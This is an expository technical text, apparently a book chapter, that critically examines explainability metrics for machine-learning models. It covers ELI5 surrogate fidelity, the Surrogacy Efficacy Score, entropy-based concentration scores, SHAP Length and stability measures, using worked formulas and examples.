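Deleting words gives the best combination of score and divergence, although this classifier doesn't use words. Deleting a word also deletes all its fragments, so a weight for the whole word can represent their combined effect. The surrogates trained on character fragments are more like the classifier, and the first of them correctly finds that only the beginning of "medication" matters, but it has worse values because it needs far more copies to learn from. An analyst who chose the explanation with the best values would get the one that highlights whole words, and would have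 no reason to suspect that "medical" might have the same effect as "medication".

In the last row, the copies are so similar to the original that the classifier gives nearly all of them the same label. The surrogate is then almost certain to agree with the classifier on the label, but its probabilities are far off. According to ELI5, a high score may mean only that the generated texts are too easy and uniform, or that the weights leave a neighbourhood too small to be interesting.

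### Real posts and real readers

The check measures how closely the surrogate matches the black-box classifier, on average, on altered copies of one post. An analyst would judge a global surrogate on a whole dataset, but this one has weights only for words and word pairs in the post it explains. If another medical post mentions asthma and insulin instead of kidneys, the surrogate has no weights for those words.

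Even for the same post, an edit a person might make can produce a text quite unlike the average copy. The small tree predicts that medicine's probability falls to about 0.65 without "kidney" and "pain". In the tutorial, deleting only these two words from the post leaves the black-box classifier's probability at 0.894. The tree's figure is too low because it comes from copies that had usually lost many other words.

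The broken copies may also be unlike any text the black-box classifier was trained on. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) argue that this can make explanations based on deleting words unfounded for complex classifiers such as BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. They propose working with whole sentences so that the altered text still resembles real text. Holding back some copies for testing doesn't solve the problem, because ELI5 generates the training and test copies in the same way.

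Neither number measures whether a reader understands the explanation. The reader may not see them, since ELI5 stores them separately from the coloured text. The "score" in the heading above the text is a different number. For the kidney-stone post it is 5.826, the surrogate's weighted sum for medicine. The probability in the heading also comes from the surrogate, so for the post in the last row of the table, a reader would see 0.958 although the classifier gives 0.565.

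One of the highlighted words the tutorial deletes is "recall", from the phrase "as i recall". One reader might think of a drug recall, while another might suspect that the classifier has picked up a quirk of how people write in the medicine newsgroup. The score would be 0.986 for both readers. A researcher could test what each reader understood by deleting a word from the post and asking what the classifier would now predict.

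## The Surrogacy Efficacy Score

The Surrogacy Efficacy Score measures how closely a very small decision tree, trained to imitate a model, agrees with that model. It extends the idea behind ELI5's fidelity check from one explanation of one document to a whole model. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Local and Global Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Predictions* as one of six metrics, most of which concern feature importance. Three of the four authors worked at Holistic AI, a London company that publishes an open-source library for checking machine-learning models, and the fourth was at the University of Michigan.

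In an online catalogue of evaluation methods, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes comparing a surrogate with the model it imitates as a common strategy and cites examples going back to 1995. Munoz and colleagues use the result to judge the model instead of the surrogate. In their reference table, low agreement means that the model's predictions are difficult to represent by simple rules, though most people would take it to mean that the tree is a poor surrogate. Holistic AI's *AI Transparency Explainability Metrics for ML Predictions* likewise presents the score as a test of whether simple rules can explain the predictions.

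If a tiny tree reproduces nearly every prediction, then simple rules describe what the model does on that data. A poor match is weaker evidence that no simple description exists, because there may be one that isn't a tree.

### Computing the score

For a classifier, the score is the share of cases that the tree and the model label the same way. It is calculated like ELI5's score, except that every case counts equally and the cases are real records instead of altered copies.

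The tree has a depth of three, so each case goes through at most three yes-or-no tests. The tree can contain up to seven tests and sort the cases into up to eight groups, with every case in a group getting the same prediction. Most tree-learning software chooses tests one at a time without optimizing the tree as a whole, so it may miss the best tree of this size. The score can therefore understate how well a tree this size could describe the model.

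The loan model that uses only missed payments and income would score 1, because a decision tree can reproduce it with just two questions. The calculation doesn't use the explanation shown to the reader, so replacing a SHAP plot with an ELI5 table, or even a single word, wouldn't change the score.

Munoz and colleagues use permutation importance, surrogates, LIME and SHAP, but not ELI5. Holistic AI lists the same options for its library, plus a version of SHAP for text.

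For regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a class, the first version of the paper uses the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the two sets of predictions. The second version, from January 2024, uses the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE). A common form of it is

$$\text{SMAPE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2\,|y'_i-y''_i|}{|y'_i|+|y''_i|}$$

Here $y'_i$ is the model's prediction for case $i$ and $y''_i$ is the tree's. If the model predicts 20 and the tree predicts 30, the error is 2 × 10/50, or 0.4. Some versions of the formula omit the factor of 2, which halves every value. Lower is better because SMAPE measures error, whereas higher is better for classification.

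SMAPE makes quantities in different units comparable, but its value depends on where zero lies. Predictions of 120 and 130 are as far apart as predictions of 20 and 30, yet the first pair has an error of only 0.08, compared with 0.4 for the second. Adding 100 to every prediction would therefore make the model look much easier to explain without making it any easier to understand.

### Results from the first two versions

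The first version tests the score on German credit records (1,000 customers and 67 variables) and on house prices (414 records and six features). Munoz and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Credit: agreement with the tree (higher is better) | House prices: RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 80% | 3.51 |
| Decision tree | 72% | 9.65 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79% | 6.59 |
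| Support vector classifier | 72% | not applicable |
| AdaBoost (many small trees combined) | 78% | 4.17 |
| Neural network | 99% | 1.23 |

The neural network scores as the easiest model to explain on both datasets. The decision tree ranks last on house prices and ties for last on credit. This nearly reverses the usual view. In an article introducing its explainability module, Holistic AI classes decision trees and linear regression as "white-box" models, which users can read directly, and neural networks with several hidden layers as black boxes.

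The low score for the decision tree may be fair. A person can read a tree with hundreds of endpoints only by following one path at a time, and eight groups will not summarize it well. The network's scores are harder to interpret. A network that put nearly every customer in the same class would agree with almost any tree trained on its predictions. If a network predicted between 28 and 32 for every house, a tree that always answered 30 would have an RMSE of at most 2. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the network had learned simple rules or very little.

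The second version uses two other datasets. One is used to track the progression of Parkinson's disease from speech tests. The other, called Adult, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Model | Parkinson's: SMAPE (lower is better) | Adult: agreement (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.395 | 0.931 |
| Random forest | 0.337 | 0.903 |
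| Gradient boosting | 0.341 | 0.947 |

Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees, often hundreds. On the Parkinson's data, both models rank as easier to explain than linear regression. On the Adult data, logistic regression ranks second, behind gradient boosting.

### Why a linear model can come last

The Parkinson's ranking looks like a mistake, but it could easily follow from using a small tree as the yardstick. Suppose that a model adds up ten features, all with the same weight, and that the features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The whole model fits on one line:

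$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{10}$$

Each feature has a variance of 1/12, so the predictions have a variance of 10/12. A tree can capture some of this by asking whether a feature is above or below a certain value. The best place to cut is the middle. The lower half then averages 0.25 and the upper half 0.75, each 0.25 away from the feature's overall average, so the question captures a variance of $0.25^2=1/16$. No question can do better, and a second question about the same feature does worse because the remaining range is narrower. Since each case gets at most three questions, the tree's share of the variance is at most

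$$\frac{3\times 1/16}{10/12}=0.225$$

The tree therefore misses at least 77.5 per cent of the variation in the model's predictions, even though the model is simple enough to work out by hand. If the model had three features instead of ten, the tree could capture 75 per cent of the variation, and with one feature, about 98 per cent. Adding features makes the sum longer to read, but the score falls much faster than the difficulty rises.

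The 22.5 per cent limit doesn't carry over directly to the Parkinson's data. Real features are seldom independent, and a tree does better when features rise and fall together, because one question then gives information about several of them. SMAPE also doesn't measure variance. The example shows how a linear model can come last, but somebody would have to examine the fitted models to confirm that this happened here.

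Holistic AI's article runs into the same difficulty in its demonstration. It trains a linear regression on ten variables from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease has progressed after a year. It then fits a surrogate tree to this model and describes the tree as easy for humans to interpret. That may well be true, but the regression has only ten weights and an intercept, so a reader who wants to know how the model works could look at those.

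The Surrogacy Efficacy Score can be very poor for linear models, even though SHAP and ELI5 both give their simplest output for these models. ELI5 prints the model's weights, and if the features are independent, a reader can understand each SHAP value without considering the others.

The Surrogacy Efficacy Score can also be perfect when a SHAP explanation is misleading, as with Lundberg and Lee's sickness score. A tree can reproduce the sickness score exactly with only two questions, about fever and cough. A nurse could see from the tree, but not from the two SHAP values of +1, that curing the cough would raise the sickness score. The perfect result applies to the tree, so she would have to see the tree to benefit.

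An analyst who chose a different surrogate could reverse the ranking. *Faithful to What?* proposes a "linearity score" for neural networks that predict quantities. It is the share of the variance in a network's predictions, $R^2$, that a linear surrogate reproduces. The two yardsticks give opposite verdicts on the two examples (the figures for the sickness score assume that the four combinations of symptoms are equally common):

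| Model | Variance captured by a tree of depth three | Variance captured by a linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten independent, uniform features | at most 22.5% | 100% |
| Sickness score | 100% | 11% |

Both models are simple. A fairer test of whether simple rules can explain a model would try several kinds of surrogate and keep the best result. Researchers would still need to test whether people understand a tree with eight leaves as easily as a sum of ten terms. Munoz and colleagues fix the tree's depth at three and do not test readers on trees of different sizes.

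### How well a constant answer would do

The agreement rates on the Adult data are high, with the tree matching the logistic regression on 93.1 per cent of people. A constant answer would also do well, as it did on ELI5's kidney-stone post, because most people in the dataset earn less than 50,000 dollars and a model trained on it will usually predict an income below that.

The model's precision and recall show how well. Precision is the share of people labelled as high earners who really are high earners, and recall is the share of real high earners whom the model labels as such. Multiplying the labelled share of the population by precision gives the proportion of people correctly labelled as high earners. Multiplying the true share of high earners by recall gives the same proportion. It follows that

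$$\text{share labelled high}=\text{true share}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

About 24 per cent of people in the data are high earners. The precision and recall that Munoz and colleagues report for the logistic regression imply that it labels about 20 per cent of people as high earners. A tree with no splits that labels everyone a low earner would therefore agree with the model on about 80 per cent of people.

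From that starting point, the tree does reasonably well. It reduces the disagreement by nearly two thirds, from about 20 per cent to 6.9 per cent. This is a good result for eight groups, but a much smaller improvement than 93.1 per cent suggests.

The remaining disagreements could also be concentrated among the people a reader cares about. Out of 1,000 people, the model labels about 200 as high earners, and the tree disagrees with it on 69. If all 69 were among those 200, the tree would miss more than a third of the model's high earners. It would miss fewer if the disagreements were spread over both groups, but the overall agreement rate would be the same, so an analyst should also report agreement for each class.

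Correcting for the constant answer can change which model looks easier to explain. Suppose one model gives a positive label to 10 per cent of cases and agrees with its tree on 94 per cent, while another gives it to 30 per cent and agrees on 91 per cent. The first has the higher score, but always answering "negative" would already agree with it on 90 per cent of cases, so its tree removes only 4 of the 10 points of disagreement. The second model's tree removes 21 of 30 points. Small gaps such as the one between 0.931 and 0.947 are therefore weak evidence of which model is easier to explain, unless both models give positive labels at the same rate.

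Regression needs a similar baseline. $R^2$ has one built in, because always answering with the average prediction gives 0. SMAPE has no built-in baseline, so a low error can be misleading. For the network that predicts between 28 and 32 for every house, always answering 30 gives a SMAPE below 0.07, which looks excellent next to the 0.337 of the best model on the Parkinson's data.

### The measures that replaced it

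In the third version of the paper, also from 2024, Munoz and colleagues replace the Surrogacy Efficacy Score with three measures of the surrogate: performance degradation, surrogate fidelity and feature stability. Holistic AI's documentation for *holisticai.explainability.metrics* lists these three but not the old score, although the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has an entry for it.

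Performance degradation compares the surrogate with the true outcomes. According to Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.explainability.metrics.surrogate._classification*, the formula for classifiers is

$$D=\frac{2\,(P_b-P_s)}{P_b+P_s}$$

where $P_b$ is the accuracy of the black-box model and $P_s$ is the accuracy of the surrogate. The ideal value is 0. If the model is right in 90 per cent of cases and the tree in 85 per cent, the degradation is 0.10/1.75, or about 0.057.

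This addresses a gap in the old score. Suppose there are two classes, the model is right in 90 per cent of cases, and the tree agrees with it in 95 per cent. If the model is right whenever they differ, the tree is right in only 85 per cent. A much simpler model might have reached 85 per cent too, so the tree could be missing the gain in accuracy that made the black-box model worth using. *Faithful to What?* reports this pattern on artificial and real regression datasets, where surrogates closely reproduced a neural network's predictions but failed to recover its gains over simpler models.

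For regression, the library compares mean squared errors instead and replaces any negative result with 0. A degradation of 0 can therefore mean that the tree was either as accurate as the model it imitates or more accurate. For classifiers, the library keeps negative values, which indicate that the tree was more accurate.

Feature stability measures how consistently the surrogate uses the same features. The library's code describes it as the similarity of the features used across *bootstraps*, which are datasets made by randomly drawing records from the original, so that some are repeated and others left out. The ideal value is 1. A low value is a useful warning, because a reader might draw different conclusions from a tree that starts with age and one that starts with income. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the model is complicated. In the sum of ten features, all ten matter equally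 and the tree can use at most seven, so the ones it uses depend on chance. Two trees can also use different features and give much the same predictions if those features are closely correlated, like some of the blood measurements in Holistic AI's diabetes example.

None of the three measures shows whether the tree reaches its predictions for the same reasons as the model. DFKI's catalogue describes one way to check, which is to compute SHAP values for both on the same cases and count how many of the top features they share. This uses SHAP only to compare the two models, so a high overlap doesn't show that anyone can understand the SHAP values.

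The third version has two case studies: classification on the Adult data and regression on US crime data. On the crime data, surrogate fidelity is 0.674 for the linear model and 0.770 for XGBoost. If 1 is the ideal value, as the word "fidelity" suggests, the linear model again looks harder to explain than a model made of many trees. The new measures therefore still have the old score's bias towards models that resemble trees, which is unavoidable while the surrogate is a tree.

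### Two definitions of fidelity

The direction of the scale is less certain than it should be. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.explainability.metrics.surrogate._regression* contains two kinds of fidelity for regression. One has a reference value of 1 and follows the formula

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|y'_i-y''_i|}{\max(|y'_i|,|y''_i|)}$$

The code adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For predictions of 20 and 30, the formula gives $1-10/30$, about 0.67. The other kind comes from a different part of the library. The function that summarizes all the metrics calls this one, labels it "Surrogate Fidelity" and lists a reference value of 0.

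A value near 1 is therefore better in the stand-alone function, while a value near 0 is better in the summary. If a report gave 0.674 and 0.770 without saying where they came from, a reader who took 0 as the ideal would conclude that the linear model was the easier one. The code seems to have been changed in a hurry. A disabled line shows that the stand-alone function once called the other definition, and the description above it belongs to feature stability.

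The stand-alone formula also behaves oddly when predictions are close to zero or have opposite signs. If the model predicts 0 and the tree predicts 0.001, the relative error is almost 1, so the pair counts as a near-total failure. If the predictions are 1 and −1, the relative error is 2 and the fidelity for that pair is −1. These cases can matter a great deal for rates that are often close to zero, but not much for quantities far from zero, such as house prices.

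Fidelity is simpler to define for classification, where it is the share of the surrogate's labels that match the model's. This is the earlier Surrogacy Efficacy Score renamed, and a surrogate that always predicts the same label can still score well.

In both the regression and the classification code, the summary function trains and tests the surrogate on the same data, whereas ELI5's TextExplainer holds back 30 per cent of its altered copies for testing. This probably makes little difference with eight groups and thousands of records, because a tree that small can't memorize much. But the library lets users replace the shallow tree with a surrogate called "tree". If an analyst lets a tree grow without limit, it can reproduce nearly every prediction it was trained on, so high fidelity doesn't show that the tree is simple or that it would match the model on new cases. The library does count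 the surrogate's rules and features, so an analyst can check its size.

The paper itself makes similar mistakes about whether high or low scores are better. In the first version, Munoz and colleagues write that a high value of their partial-dependence metric indicates high complexity, but in their reference table a high value means "easy". They also describe the importance values of the logistic regression and the neural network as less stable than those of other models, although by the table's key their lower numbers mean more stable. Such mistakes are easy to make when a higher value is better for some scores and worse for others. In the second version, a caption for the regression results names logistic regression, which is a classifier. These errors make it unwise to rely on a ranking without recomputing it.

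### The case for a cheap score

Munoz and colleagues argue that their metrics are practical because anyone who can run the model can compute them, without seeing its code or parameters. An outside auditor could therefore score a bank's loan model without the bank disclosing how it works. The score is also quick to compute, since training a tree of depth three usually takes seconds on an ordinary dataset. Testing whether people understand an explanation takes longer, because it requires participants, a suitable task and a comparison group.

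They also argue that a single number can be easier to act on than many plots. An analyst comparing twenty candidate models is unlikely to study a SHAP beeswarm plot for each. She could use the score to find models that a small tree can approximate, then look at those trees. This is probably the score's best use, because computing the score also produces the tree. If the agreement is high for every class and the tree is about as accurate as the model, the bank could replace the black-box model with the tree.

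The tree also gives each feature an importance, which Munoz and colleagues suggest feeding into their other metrics. This is less convincing, since the tree's small size is enough to make importance look concentrated. A tree with at most seven questions can use at most seven features, so at least 60 of the 67 variables in the credit data would have an importance of zero, however the original model used them.

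Another proposed use is monitoring a model after deployment. A bank could compute the score every month and investigate if it fell from, say, 0.93 to 0.82. Many of the objections to comparing different models matter less here, because the bank is comparing one model's scores over time. A linear model may always score badly, but a sudden change in its score can still be informative.

The bank would have to separate changes in the model from changes in its applicants. If the model used to reject 10 per cent of applicants and now rejects 30 per cent because more of them have missed payments, always answering "approve" used to match 90 per cent of its decisions and now matches only 70 per cent. The score could fall even though the model hasn't changed. If the bank ran each month's model on the same set of old applications, a fall would have to come from the model or from the training of the tree.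 The bank would still not know whether its loan officers had found the SHAP plots harder to read that month.

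## Scores that count how many features matter

A SHAP bar plot with two long bars is quicker to understand than one with twelve medium-length bars. Several scores capture this difference by measuring how concentrated importance is in a few features. Unlike the Surrogacy Efficacy Score, they can use the same SHAP values or ELI5 importances that a reader sees.

The usual argument for these scores is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) hypothesizes that SHAP can help experts who check alerts by pointing them to a few features that fit into working memory, unless the explanation is unreasonable. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) suggests that non-technical users may find it easier to understand that a few features dominated a prediction than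 to interpret a number for every feature.

### Measuring concentration

Besides the Surrogacy Efficacy Score, Munoz and colleagues propose three measures of how concentrated feature importance is. They first take the absolute value of each feature's importance and divide it by the total of these values, so the results add up to 1. For example, five features might then have importances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05.

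The *entropy ratio* shows how close these are to being equal:

$$S_R=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{F} f_j\ln f_j}{\ln F}$$

Here $f_j$ is the importance of feature $j$ and $F$ is the number of features. The ratio is 1 if all features matter equally, which Munoz and colleagues treat as the hardest case to understand, and 0 if one feature has all the importance. In the example it is 1.238/1.609, or about 0.77. That may seem high when two features have 80 per cent of the importance, and it is hard to say what 0.77 means to a reader.

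The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal importance:

$$S_D=\sum_{j=1}^{F} f_j\ln(F f_j)$$

Higher values now mean more concentration. The example gives 0.37. The divergence can never exceed $\ln F$, which is 1.61 for five features, although Munoz and colleagues say it can range up to infinity. Because $S_D=(1-S_R)\ln F$, the two measures always rank models with the same number of features in the same order by concentration, so reporting both adds no information.

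The third measure is the smallest share of features that together have at least 80 per cent of the importance. In the example, the first two features reach exactly 80 per cent, so the share is two out of five, or 0.4. This is the easiest of the three to interpret, but it moves in jumps. If the second importance fell to 0.29 and the third rose to 0.11, three features would be necessary and the share would be 0.6, while the entropy ratio would hardly change. (The formula that Munoz and colleagues print doesn't quite match their definition in words. Taken literally, it gives 0 for the original example.)

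A threshold such as 80 per cent needs a justification. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) report in *CLE-SH* that many studies using SHAP choose the number of "important" features subjectively, without a statistical test, and they offer a software library that chooses the number. DFKI's catalogue lists another option, which is to count the features at many thresholds and draw a curve. Munoz and colleagues suggest a similar curve that shows how many features are necessary for each share of the total importance. An analyst can see which features add little from where the curve levels off.

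All three measures depend on how many features the dataset contains, including those the model ignores. Adding five ignored columns to the example lowers the 80 per cent share from 0.4 to 0.2 and the entropy ratio from 0.77 to 0.54. The model then looks much easier to explain, although the reader still sees the same two long bars. The number of features is often more useful than the share, since 5 per cent of a hundred features is a longer list than 40 per cent of five.

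The source of the importances matters too. For the Adult income data, Munoz and colleagues compute the entropy ratio from permutation importance and again from the importances in each model's surrogate tree:

| Model | Entropy ratio, permutation importance | Entropy ratio, surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.723 | 0.241 |
| Random forest | 0.716 | 0.246 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.493 | 0.286 |

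A lower score is meant to indicate an explanation that is easier to understand. Gradient boosting ranks as the easiest model to explain in the first column and the hardest in the second. The values in the second column are all low because a tree of depth three cannot use many features. Munoz and colleagues warn that their scores depend on how the analyst obtained the feature importances.

A score for the whole model can also be a poor guide to the length of each person's explanation. Suppose a model has ten features, and each one alone decides the outcome for a different tenth of applicants. The bar plot for the whole model may show ten equal bars, with an entropy ratio of 1, while each applicant's explanation has only one bar. An applicant would find this model easy to follow, but an auditor would have to examine ten features.

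### SHAP Length and SHAP Interaction Length

*Measuring Model Understandability by means of Shapley Additive Explanations* (Mariotti, Alonso-Moral and Gatt, 2022) uses the complexity of a model's SHAP explanations to measure how understandable the model is. It proposes two measures, SHAP Length and SHAP Interaction Length. As their names indicate, the first concerns the length of the explanation and the second accounts for interactions between features.

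This approach gives different kinds of models a common unit. An analyst can count the leaves of a decision tree or the weights of a linear model, but it's hard to say how many leaves are as difficult to understand as one weight. SHAP can explain both models, so an analyst can compare the explanations instead. Mariotti and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison fairer and report that their measures are consistent with measures designed for particular kinds of models.

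The measures draw on game theory and psychology. The conditions behind Shapley's formula don't concern readers, so the claim that shorter explanations are easier to understand depends on the psychology, presumably on the limits of working memory.

Mariotti and colleagues use the measures to study the trade-off between understandability and performance in classification and regression. They think the measures could be useful in automated machine learning, where software searches through many models for a good one. Suppose model A is 90 per cent accurate and typically needs four features to explain a prediction, while model B is 91 per cent accurate and needs twelve. Neither is better on both accuracy and number of features, so a person has to choose between them. If model C is 89 per cent accurate and needs six, the software can discard it, because A is more accurate and needs fewer features.

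Lundberg and Lee's sickness score shows why interactions deserve a measure of their own. For a patient with both fever and cough, the usual SHAP values of +1 and +1 hide the interaction between the symptoms. If we separate it from the effects of the individual symptoms, the explanation becomes

$$5+5-8=2$$

Each symptom adds 5 by itself, and having both subtracts 8. This explanation has three terms instead of two, but it is clearly better for a nurse, who can see from it that curing the cough would leave a score of 5.

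With more features, however, listing interactions can quickly become impractical. Five features have 10 possible pairs and fourteen have 91, before counting interactions among three or more. One remedy is to restrict the model. *Exploring the Balance between Interpretability and Performance*, by Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt, uses neural additive models, which learn a separate curve for each feature with neural networks and add up the results. Their method lets users constrain such a model and optimize its performance and interpretability together.

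### How irregular the curves are

A short list of features doesn't show how the prediction changes as each feature changes, so Munoz and colleagues also score the shape of partial dependence curves, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. Their original score, Explainability Ease, uses the curve's second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes. They take the derivative's absolute value at several points and combine the results into one number, which is 0 for a straight line.

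Before any rescaling, this formula can give the same value to a curve that bends and one that zigzags, though most people would surely find the bend easier to describe. For example, the average predictions 0, 1, 4, 9 always rise, while 1, 2, 1, 2 go up and down. The slopes are 1, 3, 5 in the first case and 1, −1, 1 in the second, so the slope changes by 2 at every step in both.

Munoz and colleagues also label the curves, and these labels do separate the two. A curve is "Easy" if its trend is consistent, "Medium" if the trend changes once, and "Difficult" if it changes direction at least twice. In their plot captions, they attribute the labels to "region similarity", which isn't in the formula, so the software may be computing something else.

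The third version of the paper uses the *fluctuation ratio* for this purpose instead. A lower ratio means a less irregular curve. Logistic regression has a natural advantage on this measure because its curve for any one feature never changes direction, though it can flatten as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1.

Neither score can correct for the curve's averaging across people, so a feature gets a perfect value if its opposite effects on different people cancel out.

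### Whether importance is stable across cases

A reader who has seen one explanation may expect the next to look similar. Munoz and colleagues measure whether it does with two stability scores, which they compute from the SHAP or LIME explanations of individual cases. For *data stability*, they take the entropy ratio of each explanation and then measure how evenly those ratios are spread over the cases. For *feature stability*, they take how much each feature's importance varies over the cases and then measure how evenly those values are spread.

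Both scores can be perfect even when the ranking of features reverses from one applicant to another. Suppose income has an importance of 0.8 and missed payments 0.2 for half of a bank's applicants, and the values are swapped for the other half. Every explanation is equally concentrated and both features vary by the same amount, so both formulas give 1. A loan officer who learned from the first half that income matters most would be wrong about everyone in the second half.

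Munoz and colleagues have other scores that do compare rankings, but for groups, such as people predicted to have high and low incomes, rather than individuals. *Position parity* is the share of features that hold the same place in a group's ranking as in the overall ranking. *Rank alignment* depends only on whether the same features are among the top $k$ in both rankings. Both scores average the results over all values of $k$.

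Suppose the overall ranking is income, missed payments, age, but missed payments come first among rejected applicants and income second. For the top one, two and three places, rank alignment is 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.67. Position parity is 0, 0 and 1/3, which averages 0.11. The logistic regression on the Adult data has a similar gap, with a rank alignment of 0.831 and a position parity of 0.047. The rank alignment of 0.831 is less impressive than it looks, since two random rankings of many features would average about 0.5. It is also hard to tell from the position parity how far features moved, because one that slips from first to second counts the same as one that drops to last.

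### Which direction is better

The confusion over high and low values in the first version of the paper continues in the second. This table shows which values are supposed to mean that a model is easier to explain, according to the second version and to the company:

| Score | Definition in the paper | Results tables in the paper | Description by Holistic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability Ease | Low | High (ideal value 1) | Low |
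| Data and feature stability | High (close to 1) | Low (ideal value 0) | Low |

Holistic AI matches the formula for Explainability Ease but matches the results tables for stability, so a reader can't resolve the disagreement by always trusting the formulas or always trusting the tables.

The paper's definition of stability probably doesn't match what the software calculated. If half of 1,000 explanations had an entropy ratio of 0.6 and half had 0.3, the formula would still give 0.992 despite the large difference. The published values for LIME on the Adult data are between 0.013 and 0.056, which makes sense if they measure variation and lower is better. That would also fit Munoz and colleagues' statement that logistic regression has the best data stability of the three models, whereas the paper's definition would make it the worst.

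### Conflicting results on the Adult data

Even when the direction is clear, the scores can differ on which model is easier to explain. In the third version's results on the Adult data, XGBoost reaches 80 per cent of total importance with the smallest share of features, 0.083, or about one in twelve. But it has the most irregular curves, with a fluctuation ratio of 0.206, compared with 0 for logistic regression.

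The second version shows a similar conflict. Gradient boosting needs a smaller share than logistic regression (0.051 compared with 0.173), but its curve for age is "Medium", while all the curves for logistic regression are "Easy".

These results are compatible. A lender's model might look only at income, approving people who earn between 20,000 and 25,000 pounds, rejecting those who earn between 25,000 and 30,000, and approving those who earn more. The explanation "income" is as short as possible, but the curve goes up, down and up again. A reader who wants to know which feature matters most would find the XGBoost model easier, while one who wants to know what would happen if a person worked ten more hours a week would probably do better with logistic regression. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

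### Short lists that are hard and long lists that are easy

All the concentration scores assume that each feature is a separate thing for the reader to understand, so correlated features can make a model seem harder to explain than it is. Suppose a dataset records annual income in ten currencies and a model uses all ten columns equally. The entropy ratio is 1 and the 80 per cent share is 0.8, which suggests that the model is very hard to explain, but the reader only has to understand income.

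Correlation can also make a model look too simple. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and a model computes

$$101x_1-100x_2+x_3$$

For every real case this equals $x_1+x_3$, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ matter equally if they vary equally. But when all three features are 1 and their averages are 0, a version of SHAP that treats the features as independent gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ scores of +101, −100 and +1. Nearly all the importance goes to $x_1$ and $x_2$, so a reader would conclude that $x_3$ hardly matters.

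The Parkinson's results may exaggerate the importance of two closely related features. Munoz and colleagues report that the linear regression relies mainly on jitter:RAP and jitter:DDP, and they rate it the most explainable model on the scores based on permutation importance. Both features measure small irregularities in the pitch of the voice, and DDP is by definition three times RAP. A linear regression can easily give two such features large weights whose effects mostly cancel out. Shuffling only one of them removes that cancellation and makes the predictions much worse, so both features look extremely important.

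Even a short explanation can be hard to understand if the feature names are unfamiliar. Few patients would know what "jitter:DDP" means, for example. *The feature understandability scale for human-centred explainable AI* (2025) addresses this with two questionnaires about the features themselves, one with 8 items for numerical features and one with 9 for categorical ones. Analysts can use the scores to rank features by how well users understand them. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) uses such ratings to help select features.

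One-hot encoding, which turns a category into a set of yes-or-no columns, changes the feature count without changing the information. The Adult data have 14 features, but the results in the second version are consistent with 98 columns. For logistic regression, the divergence of 1.270 and the entropy ratio of 0.723 imply that $\ln F = 1.270/0.277 = 4.585$, the logarithm of 98. The lowest 80 per cent share in the results, 0.010, is also impossible with 14 features, because a single feature would be a share of 0.071.

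If an analyst merges the columns again, the scores may get worse. Suppose income has half the importance and country of birth has the other half, spread evenly over ten columns. Income and six country columns reach 80 per cent, so the share is 7 out of 11, or 0.64, and the entropy ratio is 0.77. After merging, the reader sees two rows, "income" and "country of birth". Both are needed to reach 80 per cent, so the share and the entropy ratio both rise to 1, the worst possible score, even though the explanation is much shorter.

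SHAP values are well suited to merging because they are additive. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), for example, merges the contributions of columns that mark missing values with those of the original features. In ELI5's table for the 19-year-old Titanic passenger, an analyst could likewise combine the three rows about travelling class into a single contribution of −1.182. The analyst should add the contributions before taking absolute values. Otherwise, +3 and −3 from two columns of the same feature would count as 6 instead of 0.

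Interactions between features are harder to remove. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, a forum post about tree-based models, says they are the main reason people can't read an XGBoost model of a hundred small trees. If every tree has only one split, an analyst can add up the trees that use the same feature and draw one curve per feature. But when each tree splits on several features, the effect of one depends on the others, and separate curves generally can't describe the model. A concentration score could be the same in both cases.

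### Evidence from readers

Munoz and colleagues did not test any of their scores on people. They compare models with one another and with plots of the same importances, which shows that the scores respond to differences between models. Mariotti and colleagues' abstract describes comparisons with other measures and with model performance, but no test on readers. The questionnaires about feature understandability have been statistically validated, but they measure the features, not the length of the explanation.

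Some researchers who count features acknowledge the limits of doing so. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) calls the number of features a "convenient proxy" for complexity and tests how it affects people's preferences, using explanations with three and six features. *Incremental XAI* (2024) warns that oversimplified explanations can erode trust and that cutting features limits what an explanation can express.

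Research on concepts, the recognizable parts or properties that an explanation can name, provides some evidence for short explanations. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts per explanation, and that accuracy was highest with a maximum of 8. This supports limiting the number of items, but it doesn't validate an entropy ratio or an 80 per cent share, because both can improve while the number of items stays the same.

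The evidence for scoring curves by their irregularity is more direct. In an experiment with 57 participants and 144 plots of how a feature affects a model's output, the number of peaks and troughs explained 86.4% of the variance in ratings of mental effort. This is good support for counting changes of direction. But the ratings only measure how demanding the plots felt. A person can find a straight line easy to read and still misread it, for instance by mistaking an average effect for the effect on their own prediction.

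## Testing short SHAP explanations for accuracy

SHAP values add up to the model's output only if the explanation includes every feature. Few people will read an explanation with thirty features, so analysts often show only the four or five with the largest values. Scores such as SHAP Length rate a shorter explanation as easier to understand, but they don't measure how closely it still matches the model's prediction.

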